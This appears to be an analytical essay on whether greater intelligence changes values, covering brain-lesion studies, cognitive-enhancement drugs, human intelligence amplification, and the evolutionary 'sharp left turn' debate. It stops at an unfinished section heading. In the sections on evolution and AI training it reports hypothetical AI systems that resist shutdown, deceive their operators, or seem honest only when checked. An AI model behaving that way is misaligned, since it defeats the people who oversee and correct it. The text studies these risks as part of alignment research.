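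These results suggest that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire concern for others, and that a later injury there harms their judgments less than their ability to act on them. A child may learn not to hit partly because she feels bad when her friend cries or her father is angry. If an injury prevents those feelings, she may never come to care about the rule, however often she hears it. An adult who accepted the rule before his injury can still repeat it, and may mean it, even if he no longer has the feelings that used to stop him from breaking it.

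The evidence for this is limited. Two patients can't represent everyone with early injuries, and doctors are more likely to hear about children who get into trouble than about those who don't. People at home and at school may also treat a child with a brain injury differently. Taber-Thomas and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because both of their groups had damage to the same region. However, it used hypothetical cases, and the injuries may have differed in size or exact location.

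If early injuries do have this effect, normal intelligence and a good upbringing are not always enough to make a person decent. This is a problem for rationalists, because the two patients could reason well about other things and had surely heard the usual arguments against stealing. Rationalists can reply that an IQ test leaves out part of what it means to be rational, but then their claim no longer predicts that people become more moral as their IQ or raw ability rises.

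### Why a loss is not a gain in reverse

People can lose much of their reasoning ability while keeping their concern for others, and the reverse also happens. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation. Either finding alone would have a simpler explanation. For example, if patients only ever lost their concern for others first, that concern might just be more fragile than reasoning. Together, the findings show that reasoning and caring depend on partly different parts of the brain. They also fit the orthogonality thesis, since EVR and the patients with early injuries combined normal or high intelligence with very different values.

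However, two things that can fail separately may still affect each other when both are working. A car's brakes can fail while its engine still runs, but a more powerful engine puts more strain on the brakes.

A large gain in intelligence might affect values even if a large loss doesn't. One reason is that people may need intelligence to acquire a value but not to keep it. A woman might have come to care about strangers through years of reading and arguing, and still care about them after Alzheimer's has left her unable to follow an argument. This wouldn't show that she could have formed her values without her earlier intelligence, or that a more intelligent woman would have formed the same ones.

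Dementia also rarely gives people new ideas. A devout man with Alzheimer's is unlikely to come across a convincing argument that God doesn't exist, or to start doubting his love for his children because of its evolutionary origin. He would be much more likely to do so if his reasoning greatly improved. His faith may therefore survive partly because his illness makes him less likely to question it.

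Someone who is losing her mental ability also has fewer opportunities to do harm. Her family takes over her bank account and car keys, so nobody finds out whether she would still be honest with a great deal of money or power. A gain in intelligence would be a much harder test of honesty, because it gives people more temptations and better ways to avoid punishment.

For the same reasons, the changes in bvFTD don't predict how a gain in intelligence would affect values. The patients became less caring because the disease destroyed tissue they needed for caring, and becoming more intelligent need not damage that tissue. But a drug or implant that improved reasoning while disturbing the ventromedial cortex might have a similar effect. If it did, the patient would become less caring as his IQ rose, and his wife would probably be the first to notice.

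## Making people more intelligent on purpose

Students and office workers already take prescription stimulants in the hope of thinking better, and a few researchers want to produce people more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. The stimulants barely raise intelligence, so trials of them are a weak test of whether a gain in intelligence changes values. Trials of a more effective drug ought to be the best test, because experimenters can decide at random who gets the drug, which they can't do with growing up or dementia.

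### Drugs for healthy people

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared three drugs with placebo in healthy, rested adults. The table gives the average improvements, measured in standard deviations.

| Drug | Studies | Overall | Largest gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | 24 | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) |
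| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating of memory (0.28) |
| d-amphetamine | 10 | None found | None found |

An improvement of 0.21 standard deviations equals about three IQ points. It would lift an average person to about the 58th percentile until the drug wore off.

The drugs may not help at all on harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people each of these drugs and a placebo in separate sessions, and asked them to pick the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. On methylphenidate and d-amphetamine, participants spent longer on each puzzle and tried more moves. But they didn't find the best solution more often, and the sets they settled on were worth slightly less because they searched less systematically. People who made better moves than average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

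Roberts and colleagues pooled only tests of thinking. *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* (Müller, Rowe and colleagues, 2013) also measured motivation, but enjoying a puzzle is not a value. Even a trial that used Schwartz's questionnaire would probably not detect a change in values. Suppose the correlation of .30 between intelligence and authoritarianism were wholly causal, and intelligence affected some value just as strongly. A gain of 0.21 standard deviations in intelligence would then move that value by only 0.06 standard deviations. Researchers would need nearly 4,000 people on the drug and as many on placebo to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change.

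A much smaller trial did find a change in moral conduct, though apparently not because participants were thinking better. In *Beyond attention*, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026) gave 151 healthy adults methylphenidate, atomoxetine (another drug that improves attention) or a placebo. About ninety minutes later, each participant rolled a die under a cup 25 times, alone in a room. Before each roll, a computer listed the three numbers that would earn £1, and afterwards the participant typed in the result. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but an honest group should report winning about half the time.

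People on placebo reported winning 61 percent of their rolls, so they must have lied about roughly 22 percent of the rolls they lost. People on methylphenidate reported winning 53.7 percent, which implies that they lied about 7 percent of their losing rolls (Kappes and colleagues report 6 percent). The atomoxetine group fell in between and did not differ clearly from either group. Methylphenidate also sped up people's reactions on a test of attention, but those whose reactions improved most were not more honest. The drug had no clear effect on how much of £20 people gave to charity, or on their patience or willingness to take risks.

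Other researchers need to repeat this experiment. If methylphenidate had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance about 1.3 percent of the time. But Kappes and colleagues compared three pairs of groups, and if neither drug had an effect, the chance that at least one pair would differ this much is up to 4 percent. They also report that such a difference appeared in only 2 of 100,000 simulated experiments, but the simulated participants never lied, so the simulations don't rule out that the placebo group happened to contain more cheats. An earlier study of 22 boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder found that methylphenidate *increased* cheating among those who took it on the first day of testing.

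Drugs that people don't take to think better can also change moral choices. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* reports that one dose of the antidepressant citalopram nearly doubled what people would pay to avoid harming others. A future drug might therefore raise intelligence and separately change how people treat each other. Its users might not expect the second effect. Kappes and colleagues offered 575 Americans $2 for correctly guessing how methylphenidate had affected cheating, and only 12 percent correctly expected a large fall. People who had taken such drugs guessed no better. A student who takes a pill to concentrate has not agreed to its effect on her honesty, even if she would welcome it. That effect would also last only a few hours, which is far from a lasting change in her standards.

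### Seven standard deviations

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt online), who works on the subject, proposes creating many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above the mean. He expects about one person in a trillion to have an IQ that high. He believes that building advanced AI safely will require solving philosophical problems that no one now alive could solve in time. He doesn't aim higher because every further change to how humans develop adds risk.

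Benson-Tilsen discusses a general reason to expect side effects, which he calls Algernon's law. If evolution could have made brains more intelligent through some change but didn't, the change probably didn't help people reproduce, and may have had a drawback. Some drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burns more energy isn't a problem where food is plentiful. But it would matter a great deal if the change made parents care less about their children.

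| Route | What it would involve | Benson-Tilsen's main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | Making a baby from a cell with many gene variants linked to high IQ | Nobody yet knows how to get such a cell to develop healthily; the child can't consent and has to grow up |
| Gene editing in adults | Putting the same variants into brain cells | Much of the brain's development is over, so two or three standard deviations at best |
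| Brain emulation | Scanning a brain, simulating it in software, then improving the software | Scientists understand too little about slow processes in neurons; high risk of value drift |
| Electrical connections | Linking distant areas of one brain, or two people's brains | Within one brain, probably needs over a million connections, and implants have fewer than 10,000; between two brains, far fewer might do, but problem-solving might not improve much |
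| Transplanted neurons | Growing over 100 million neurons and adding them to a brain | Risky surgery, and the new tissue may not integrate |
| Signalling molecules | Reviving a child's capacity to learn, for example | Unknown side effects; some capacities may be gone for good |

He also considers tools such as search engines and methods of thinking such as mathematical proof, but doubts they can much improve the central part of human thought. He dismisses today's drugs as far too weak.

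Benson-Tilsen thinks germline engineering is the method that will work. His estimate starts from a polygenic score that explains at least 12 percent of the variation in IQ, and so correlates with IQ at about √.12, or .35. He rounds this down to a third. Choosing a genome ten standard deviations above average on the score should then raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Gaining all seven standard deviations this way would require a score that correlates with IQ at .7 and so explains about half the variation. The gain might be smaller than he estimates, because such scores predict IQ less well within families than between them.

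Germline engineering can't make anyone's values drift, because a child whose parents chose her genome has no earlier values to lose. We can only ask what values she will form. Comparisons between more and less intelligent adults address that question more directly than studies of whether people's values stay stable, though nearly all the adults compared are far below an IQ of 205.

An emulation, by contrast, starts as a copy of someone who already has values, and Benson-Tilsen considers the risk of value drift "much higher" for this route than for the others. Structures beneath the cortex do much to determine what a person wants, though in an ordinary child upbringing also plays a part. These structures are more varied than the cortex, so they would take much more work to model. Researchers would copy what they could and fill in the gaps by trial and error.

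Trial and error would favour whatever the researchers tested. They would notice immediately if the copy couldn't do algebra, but might take much longer to notice that it no longer loved its children. The patient EVR, who wrecked his life after losing much of his ventromedial cortex, still did well on IQ tests and in Kohlberg's moral interview. If the original person survived the scan, researchers could give both the same choices and compare their responses, though the original's family might be better at spotting differences.

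### How amplification could change values

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026) lists ways human intelligence amplification (HIA) might make an AI catastrophe more likely. Several are about values. He says he doesn't believe many of the arguments on the list, at least as stated.

One concern is that amplification would raise some traits and not others. Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems that depend on thinking, which leaves out kindness and conscientiousness. In practice, people would try to raise IQ because it is easy to measure. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. She wouldn't do much harm if she also gained an adult's self-control, but the result would be disastrous if she didn't, even though her values could stay the same in either case.

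Another worry is that society has no practice raising highly amplified people, so it might be worse at teaching them values, finding them suitable company and noticing when they lie. This worry seems well founded, because children become decent partly through years of correction by adults and other children. A seven-year-old who can out-argue every adult she knows may escape much of that correction.

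If most of society disapproved of the technology, the people who used it anyway might be more reckless or selfish than average. Some parents might want clever children to serve a cause. Persecution could make amplified people antisocial or nihilistic. People who were not amplified might give up some of their values if they came to feel that they no longer had a say in their own future.

Benson-Tilsen also suggests that amplification would speed up technology more than moral improvement. Difficult research needs new ideas, while changing people's values may depend more on patient persuasion and time to think about what they care about. American opinion on same-sex marriage changed in a few years without any known gain in reasoning, so some moral change doesn't depend on greater intelligence.

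He makes the case in favour in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, where he says that wisdom and judgement are themselves difficult mental tasks, and that "even values depend on understanding". If so, more intelligent people should be better at working out what is worth wanting, though good values may require more than understanding.

He also uses Bostrom's reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people *less* intelligent would make the world safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly right, so an increase would probably help. His later post contains a reply to this. Laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change could do harm even if the present level has no other advantage.

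### Are people "pre-aligned"?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, want society to invest in amplifying human intelligence so that smarter researchers can find a way to build AI safely. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI systems don't, using "aligned" broadly to mean wanting what is good for people. In their view, even the smartest humans have the same basic concern for others as everyone else.

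They attach several conditions to this claim:

- Amplified people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else.
- Their intelligence would rise slowly, to only "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.
- They would be visibly altruistic from the start.
- They would work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a seizure of power even then, but they expect the problem to be manageable.

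Within the range of intelligence that psychologists have studied, the claim about the smartest humans is roughly right. Intelligence is only modestly linked to values, and psychopathy is only weakly linked to IQ. But this means that some very intelligent people care little about others, so the plan depends on choosing altruists.

Choosing them would be complicated, because concern for others seems to be one of the less stable values. Among the couples Kelly tested twice, scores for it correlated at only about .45 over twenty years, after correction for measurement error. Suppose a candidate cares more about others than 98 percent of people do, about two standard deviations above average. Twenty years later, even without any amplification, she could expect to be 0.9 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 82 percent of people. Candidates would also have a strong reason to fake altruism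 if it decided who was chosen.

It would be hard to meet all the conditions at once. An embryo has no record of altruism, so germline engineers could select only the parents for it. Benson-Tilsen also thinks restricting amplification to good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught, and in his later post he assumes that anyone could have it. Gene editing in adults fits the conditions better. If it could add two or three standard deviations, a kind scientist with an IQ of 150 might reach 180 or more, and her colleagues could check on her after each step. But Benson-Tilsen considers that gain optimistic, and editing may damage the DNA in her brain cells.

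Keeping the same brain architecture also doesn't guarantee that a person's values will survive. EVR's brain was an ordinary human one apart from the damage around his tumour. Whether the parts of the brain involved in caring about others still work matters more than how similar the brain remains overall.

### Ordinary status drives

Soares made a related proposal in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He argued that nobody understands modern AI well enough to make it safe, and recommended other routes to a good future, such as uploading (brain emulation). John David Pressman commented that if Soares was so afraid of smarter machines, he could not be comfortable with "300+ IQ humans walking around with normal status drives and animal instincts".

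Pressman thinks the disagreement is about how far to trust a complex system that nobody can take apart and check piece by piece. He argues that if Soares won't trust an artificial neural network for that reason, he shouldn't trust an amplified brain either, because nobody can check a brain that way. Pressman trusts neural networks more than Soares does. He was accusing Soares of inconsistency, not arguing that intelligent people are dangerous.

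The objection is weaker against modest amplification. An IQ of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above the mean, nearly twice as far as Benson-Tilsen wants to go and presumably much further than "one or two steps" beyond Einstein. The objection has more force against uploading, because software does not have to stop at any particular level of intelligence and its designers might have copied the person's motives badly.

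Defenders of amplification reply that most people already care about others to some extent, and that there is no obvious reason why they should stop unless amplification drastically rearranged their brains. A language model, by contrast, may give kind answers without caring about anyone, so making it more capable might reveal aims that have nothing to do with kindness. One participant in the same discussion pointed out that every human is born into a world where other people hold power, so we have seen how people with power treat others, even though we can't fully explain it.

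This is a good reason to think that amplified people would keep their motives. But Pressman points out that those motives include a desire for status, which would presumably survive too. An ambitious man of average intelligence might bully his colleagues, but they can complain or leave. If he became far more intelligent than everyone around him, they might not be able to stop him, even if his motives hadn't changed.

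Human concern for others also has limits. Another participant described it as a tendency to care for one's own group. The Swiss children, for example, shared their sweets with schoolmates but rarely with outsiders. Amplified people might come to see each other as their group and everyone else as outsiders.

An analogy in Soares's own post shows that the problem is even worse. Suppose a country wants to know whether Bob would make a safe dictator, so it first lets him play dictator of his town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still throw him out, so his good behaviour doesn't show what he would do with an army. Soares uses the example to explain why tests of AI systems may mislead, but a trial period for an amplified scientist would have the same weakness. Historical evidence about people with power is also limited, because it comes from rulers whose rivals were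 about as intelligent as they were.

### Would more intelligent people be more moral?

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris claims that there are only two reliable ways to make people more moral: traditional upbringing and education, and improving their mental abilities in general. He thinks targeting moral emotions directly is unlikely to work.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that humans can now wipe out life on Earth, and that traditional moral education probably won't make people good enough to avoid doing so. They therefore want researchers to look for genetic or other biological ways to make people more moral (moral bioenhancement). They also argue that cognitive enhancement adds to the danger, because it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. *The epidemiology of moral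 bioenhancement* describes their aim as closing the gap between what humans can collectively do and how morally they behave.

Benson-Tilsen also believes that harming is easier than helping, but draws the opposite conclusion. He expects extra intelligence to increase people's power to help more than their power to harm, because helping depends more on understanding. Operating on a patient successfully, for example, takes far more knowledge than wounding one with a knife. Who is right probably depends on how much harm people can already do. If ordinary people could already cause the worst harms, extra intelligence would mostly help those trying to stop them. But few people today could design a deadly virus, and if amplification enabled millions to do it, a single malicious person might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

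The evidence from people supports each side on different points. Schooling does change attitudes, partly through what schools teach, as Harris would expect. But mental ability by itself seems to have had little to do with many moral changes, and the patients injured in infancy had normal intelligence and good homes. The methylphenidate study, which Savulescu co-authored, also counts against Harris if its result holds up, because the drug made people more honest without any sign that better attention was responsible.

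The debate is also about what counts as making someone more moral. In his book *How to be Good*, Harris objected that moral bioenhancement undermines moral reasoning. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu reply that effective moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning. Harris's answer, *Moral Blindness* (2016), discusses the difference between making people more moral and only making them more motivated to be moral. A sincere inquisitor with stronger moral motivation might burn more heretics, so making him more moral would require better reasons as well as stronger motivation.

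Persson and Savulescu also imagine a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents them from committing atrocities. Harris objected in his book that this would undermine freedom. Persson and Savulescu reply that people would keep much of their freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the restrictions. In his answer, Harris still asks whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it takes away a person's chance to choose to be good. The machine would stop a would-be murderer from killing without removing his desire to kill, so his values would survive.

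A further reply to Harris, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, points out that people who are capable of acting morally often give in to temptation. Altering their emotions might therefore help them live up to values they already hold. A father who wants to be patient with his children and takes a drug that calms his temper has arguably brought his conduct closer to his values without changing the values themselves.

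### What a genius might lose

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly want to know whether amplified people would treat everyone else well. In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar worries instead about radical enhancement itself, arguing that changes such as giving people "monumental intellects" would destroy values that give human lives their meaning. A gain of seven standard deviations would surely count as radical. Agar thinks what makes an experience valuable depends partly on one's species, so humans have a strong reason to remain human.

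A review of Agar's later book *Truly Human Enhancement* describes his example of a computer chip that lets its owner play chess as well as Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov. Agar says someone with the chip would miss out on developing their talent over many years, and that chess would lose its point if every player had one. The reviewer answers that players could still be ingenious unless the chip contained every possible game.

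The loss that Agar describes could happen in two ways. After getting the chip, a man might still value hard-won mastery but have nothing left to master, much as a believer may still value obedience to God after concluding that God doesn't exist. Or he might stop caring about mastery and enjoy his effortless wins. His later contentment wouldn't settle Agar's question, which is what people have reason to want while they are still human.

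Growing up also permanently ends some pleasures. A four-year-old can spend a happy afternoon in a cardboard box, and few adults wish they still could. Agar might reply that adults gain other *human* experiences, whereas nobody knows what a person with an IQ of 205 would gain. That uncertainty gives adults a reason to prefer small increases in intelligence, since someone who had gained 15 IQ points could still remember what she used to enjoy and decide whether to continue.

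## The evolution of human intelligence

The largest known gain in intelligence happened to a whole species over millions of years. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived six or seven million years ago and was presumably about as capable as a modern ape, while its human descendants can build rockets. Some writers on AI use this history to argue that a mind trained to behave well may pursue something else once it becomes far more capable.

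### The argument from evolution

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), and later Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever made our ancestors better at passing on their genes, through their own children or through relatives. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced minds that wanted other things, such as sex, sweet food and status. In the conditions of the time, people who wanted those things tended to leave more descendants.
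3. Once people were capable enough, they found ways to get what they wanted without the reproductive benefit. They invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.
4. AI developers also reward behaviour, and can't directly choose what the resulting system wants.
5. What training rewards can therefore come apart from what a more capable system pursues.

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the book uses evolution to warn people who expect that repeatedly selecting friendly AI systems will produce friendly ones. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, so the gap between what they wanted and what was good for them was small. He says the gap became large when people invented Oreos and Doritos.

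In a 2022 post, Soares expects that at some point an AI system will begin to do well in fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, and that its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He imagines a company whose system answers moral questions correctly and lets its operators remove it from video games. The company concludes that alignment is easy, but after the turn the system starts to resist shutdown and deceive its operators.

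He gives two reasons. First, a system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, so training on enough of them should make it good at thinking in general, but nothing comparable moves its aims towards those of its developers. Second, a system that plans well will see that it can't achieve much once someone switches it off, so better planning works against any habit of accepting shutdown.

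### What people wanted all along

This argument can conflate whether humans ever wanted what selection favoured with whether they kept wanting the same things as they became more capable.

Hardly anyone has ever wanted to spread their genes, so people who use contraception haven't given up that desire. Our ancestors wanted sex, and they loved the children who resulted. A man who wanted to maximise his genetic fitness today would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, but few men show any interest. Contraception is therefore good evidence that selecting for one result can produce minds that want something else, but not that minds lose their original desires as they become more capable.

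The examples work only because human desires did survive. Contraception is popular because people still want sex after learning how to prevent pregnancy, and nobody would buy sweeteners if intelligence had stopped us from liking sugar. Soares similarly says in a footnote that clever people are eager for more accurate beliefs, but that people aren't tempted to rewire their brains so that they stop enjoying good meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires. Omohundro would expect this of agents that protect their goals. For an AI developer, the danger would then be that a system forms the wrong values in training and keeps them.

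Some other human drives also seem to have lasted.

| Drive | How it probably helped our ancestors' genes | What people do with it now |
|---|---|---|
| Parental love | It kept children alive | Have one or two children and spend heavily on them; adopt the children of strangers |
| Friendship | It provided allies in hunger and in fights | Stay close to friends abroad who could never help in an emergency |
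| Status-seeking | It brought mates, food and allies | Compete for chess titles and literary prizes |

Chimpanzee mothers care for their young for years, and chimpanzees form alliances and compete for rank. The common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans probably did too, in which case some form of all three drives lasted through the entire increase in intelligence from ape to human.

But we know only about the drives that survived, since one that disappeared a million years ago would have left no fossil. Natural selection also had time to reverse any harmful changes to these drives. If greater intelligence had tended to weaken parental love, affected parents would have lost more children, and genes that restored the love would have spread. No such process maintains the values of a person who becomes more intelligent in middle age.

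This problem doesn't apply to the last few centuries, because people's powers grew too quickly for selection to have changed their brains much. Parents with smartphones and antibiotics still love their children, and a mother of one who uses contraception needn't love her child any less than a mother of eight does. However, most of this growth was in capability, through tools and accumulated knowledge. It shows that parental love can survive new options, but not that it would survive a much better brain.

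An online discussion of status-seeking led to a disagreement about how well natural selection gave humans lasting goals. One view was that people do aim their intelligence at status. A child isn't born knowing what a professorship is, but she may learn that people admire professors and then plan for twenty years to become one. If a process as crude as natural selection could produce that, giving a mind a lasting goal may not be so hard. A supporter of this conclusion added that romantic love, curiosity and altruism had also carried over to modern life. The reply was that most of these are drives rather than goals. Curiosity can lead someone from one book to the next without her ever planning to be curious, and few people organise their lives to get as much romantic love as possible.

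A drive need not be a value, because a person can be curious without treating curiosity as a standard for judging anything. Parental love usually does involve a value, since parents feel that they have failed if they neglect a child. It is therefore a better test of whether human values survive changes in intelligence than curiosity or a sweet tooth is.

AI systems may not have human drives. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on what we can learn about advanced AI from natural selection, describes the view that they won't want to dominate because they aren't products of natural selection. It also mentions the usual reply, that power is useful for almost any goal, so a system could seek it without anything like the human love of status.

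### Genes and lifetimes

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the comparison rests on a mistake about what selection acts on. A person's genes build a brain that can learn, with circuits that make some experiences rewarding. She forms her values during her life rather than inheriting them in her genes. Selection may change which genes are common in the next generation, but it doesn't adjust her values when she starts to want something that won't help her reproduce.

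A hunter-gatherer and an office worker are two minds that learned their values in different places, or as Pope puts it, in different "training runs". AI developers worry about a single system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. On Pope's account, evolution provides no example of that. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in an answer to *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, likewise says that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime.

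Pope explains the taste for ice cream in the same way. A child eats some, her reward circuits respond, and she wants more. She didn't start with a love of healthy food and lose it when she tried a new dessert. Pope concludes that AI developers shouldn't reward systems for bad actions, though he admits this isn't easy, because they often don't know exactly what their methods reward.

Pope is right that contraception doesn't show values failing inside one learner. But people sometimes gain powerful new options after their desires have formed. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many of the first women to take it had grown up when sex carried a serious risk of pregnancy. The pill changed what they did, and nobody had to retrain them to want sex without getting pregnant. Their values could stay the same while the link between those values and reproduction broke.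 An AI system that wants something slightly different from what its developers intended could likewise behave well for years, until it gained an option that its training never included.

The sharp left turn is also a claim about how suddenly abilities grow, and Pope thinks culture explains the human case. Most of what an animal learns dies with it. When humans began to pass on what they had learned, each generation could build on the last. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two small updates per second and that a generation lasts twenty years. That gives

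$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

updates per lifetime. Selection makes one update per generation. If even one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their descendants, culture moves roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

AI developers have no comparable reserve to use, because they already put most of their computing power into training large models, instead of training millions of tiny ones, deleting them and slightly adjusting the design. Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather and improve their own training data. He considers the data route riskier, because a model's values come much more from its data than from its design, and a system that keeps choosing its own data could move away from values people share. However, he expects that developers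 can experiment with both processes before they become dangerous.

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, an invented dialogue, isn't persuaded by such differences. He says that human evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence inside it, and that AI companies appear to be following the same path. That is a reason to take the example seriously, but we can't tell from one example whether the gap between reward and desire comes from optimisation in general or from something specific to natural selection, such as its inability to correct a person during her life.

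*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also considers the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI systems will act autonomously or under human supervision. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

### Knowing what you were selected for

Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have wanted to maximise it, and selection could hardly favour brains that valued it. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its body before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. A language model, by contrast, learns from human writing what people mean by honesty, kindness and harm, so its developers can reward conduct that depends on those concepts.

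Soares replies that understanding an aim doesn't make a mind adopt it. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence would be more willing to remove their hunger and eat only for the sake of their genes. Modern biologists understand genetic fitness very well and still use contraception. Knowing right from wrong wasn't enough for the brain-injured patient EVR, either.

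The biologists are a weaker example than they seem, because they learned about genetic fitness after they had formed most of their desires, and nothing in their brains rewarded them for caring about it. AI developers can teach a model the concept of honesty first and then repeatedly reward it for being honest. That could connect the concept to the model's aims, or it could teach the model to seem honest when someone might be checking. The result depends on the training, so evidence from trained models is more useful here than evidence from biologists.

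### Breeding friendly animals

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training, because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction) would quite likely be so across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully kept the breeding going, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

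*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops this idea with dogs. (Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, makes many small changes to the network's internal numbers, or weights.) Over some ten thousand years with humans, dogs have developed lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and strong hormonal responses to human faces. Dogs of many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most that do are from breeds that people selected for aggression.

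The essay argues that AI developers have advantages over dog breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to each example. Breeders and developers can both choose what to reward. Parents can't fully do this, because a child's brain may make lying or bullying feel good whatever the parents say. But the essay doesn't claim that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since it might decide that humans were mediocre owners and replace them with something more attentive.

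People have made dogs friendly by selection, but nobody has bred them to be vastly more intelligent than wolves, so they are also weak evidence about whether friendliness survives a gain in intelligence. Christiano expects that it would last far beyond human ability, but this is a guess, since nobody has run such a breeding programme.

One of Soares's colleagues answered the breeding comparison with an example about tigers. A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to humans, but its prey have trouble telling orange from green, so the coat works as camouflage. Selection acted only on what the prey could see. Developers may similarly train a system that passes all their tests but differs from what they wanted in a way the tests don't detect. Even dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal, produced pugs that struggle to breathe when they bred for flat faces.

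A critic objected that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit their training data, so the many strange systems that could pass the tests are not all equally likely. The colleague accepted that this tendency exists but doubted it was strong enough. The simplest pattern that fits the data might still not be the one the developers intended.

The philosopher Will MacAskill adds that developers can observe a system in many situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave, and can partly examine what happens inside it. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares replied that the book uses evolution only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated. Their bleak conclusion also relies on the claim that some complications will be hard to find or fix, because they appear only after an AI system has reflected for a long time, corrected itself or built other AI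 systems.

This defence makes the argument more reasonable, but human evolution then supports only part of it. Breeders can correct a bad temper in the next litter if they see it. But they can't see how an animal would use power it has never had, and the same problem arises with Bob, Soares's imaginary dictator.

### Did changing values limit human intelligence?

A more speculative idea is that value drift itself kept humans from becoming more intelligent. In terms of Algernon's law, the drawback of greater intelligence would be a change in what people wanted. Suppose a genetic change made people better at finding food, so that 5 percent more of their children survived, but also made them more likely to argue themselves into celibacy or lose interest in family life, so that they had 6 percent fewer children. They would end up with about 1 percent fewer surviving children (1.05 × 0.94 ≈ 0.99),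 so selection would work against the change even though it made people more capable.

Some of this would not be value drift. A clever man who has found a way to enjoy sex without having children may have exactly the same values as his neighbours. It also would not be drift if a gene made someone indifferent to children from birth, just as it would not be if a baby were genetically engineered that way.

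Human intelligence may also have stopped where it did for simpler reasons. Brains use a lot of energy, and babies with larger heads are harder to deliver. The modest links between intelligence and values among living adults don't suggest that a slightly more intelligent ancestor would have cared much less about family. But they can't show what would have happened at much higher intelligence.

Researchers could test the idea by identifying gene variants that raise intelligence and checking whether siblings who carry more of them care less about having or raising children. They would need to repeat the comparison in populations without modern contraception or long schooling, since an intelligent woman today may have fewer children only because she spends her twenties at university. Ancient DNA could show whether the variants stopped spreading at some point. A halt would fit the energy explanation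 equally well, so the hypothesis also needs evidence that carriers wanted different things.

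## What has been measured in AI systems as they grew more capable

Most AI systems whose values researchers have tried to measure are large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time. Developers usually train these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights until it is good at predicting the next word in a huge collection of books, websites and computer code. Predicting well requires some grasp of how different kinds of people write, so a pretrained model can continue a text in almost any character's voice. In the second stage, developers reward the kinds of answers they want, and the model comes to respond mostly as one character, a helpful assistant. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this second stage mainly changes a model's style and leaves intact much of what it learned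 in pretraining.

A "more capable model" is usually a new system. Developers typically train it with more data or computing power than its predecessor, and often change the further training too. Comparing the two models is therefore more like comparing two adults of different IQ than watching a child develop. Researchers can also follow a single model through further training, which changes its weights, or through one long task, in which the weights stay fixed and only the text it is working from grows. Of these, further training most resembles a mind changing over time, but the best-known experiments on it did not make the model more capable.

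### Choosing between outcomes

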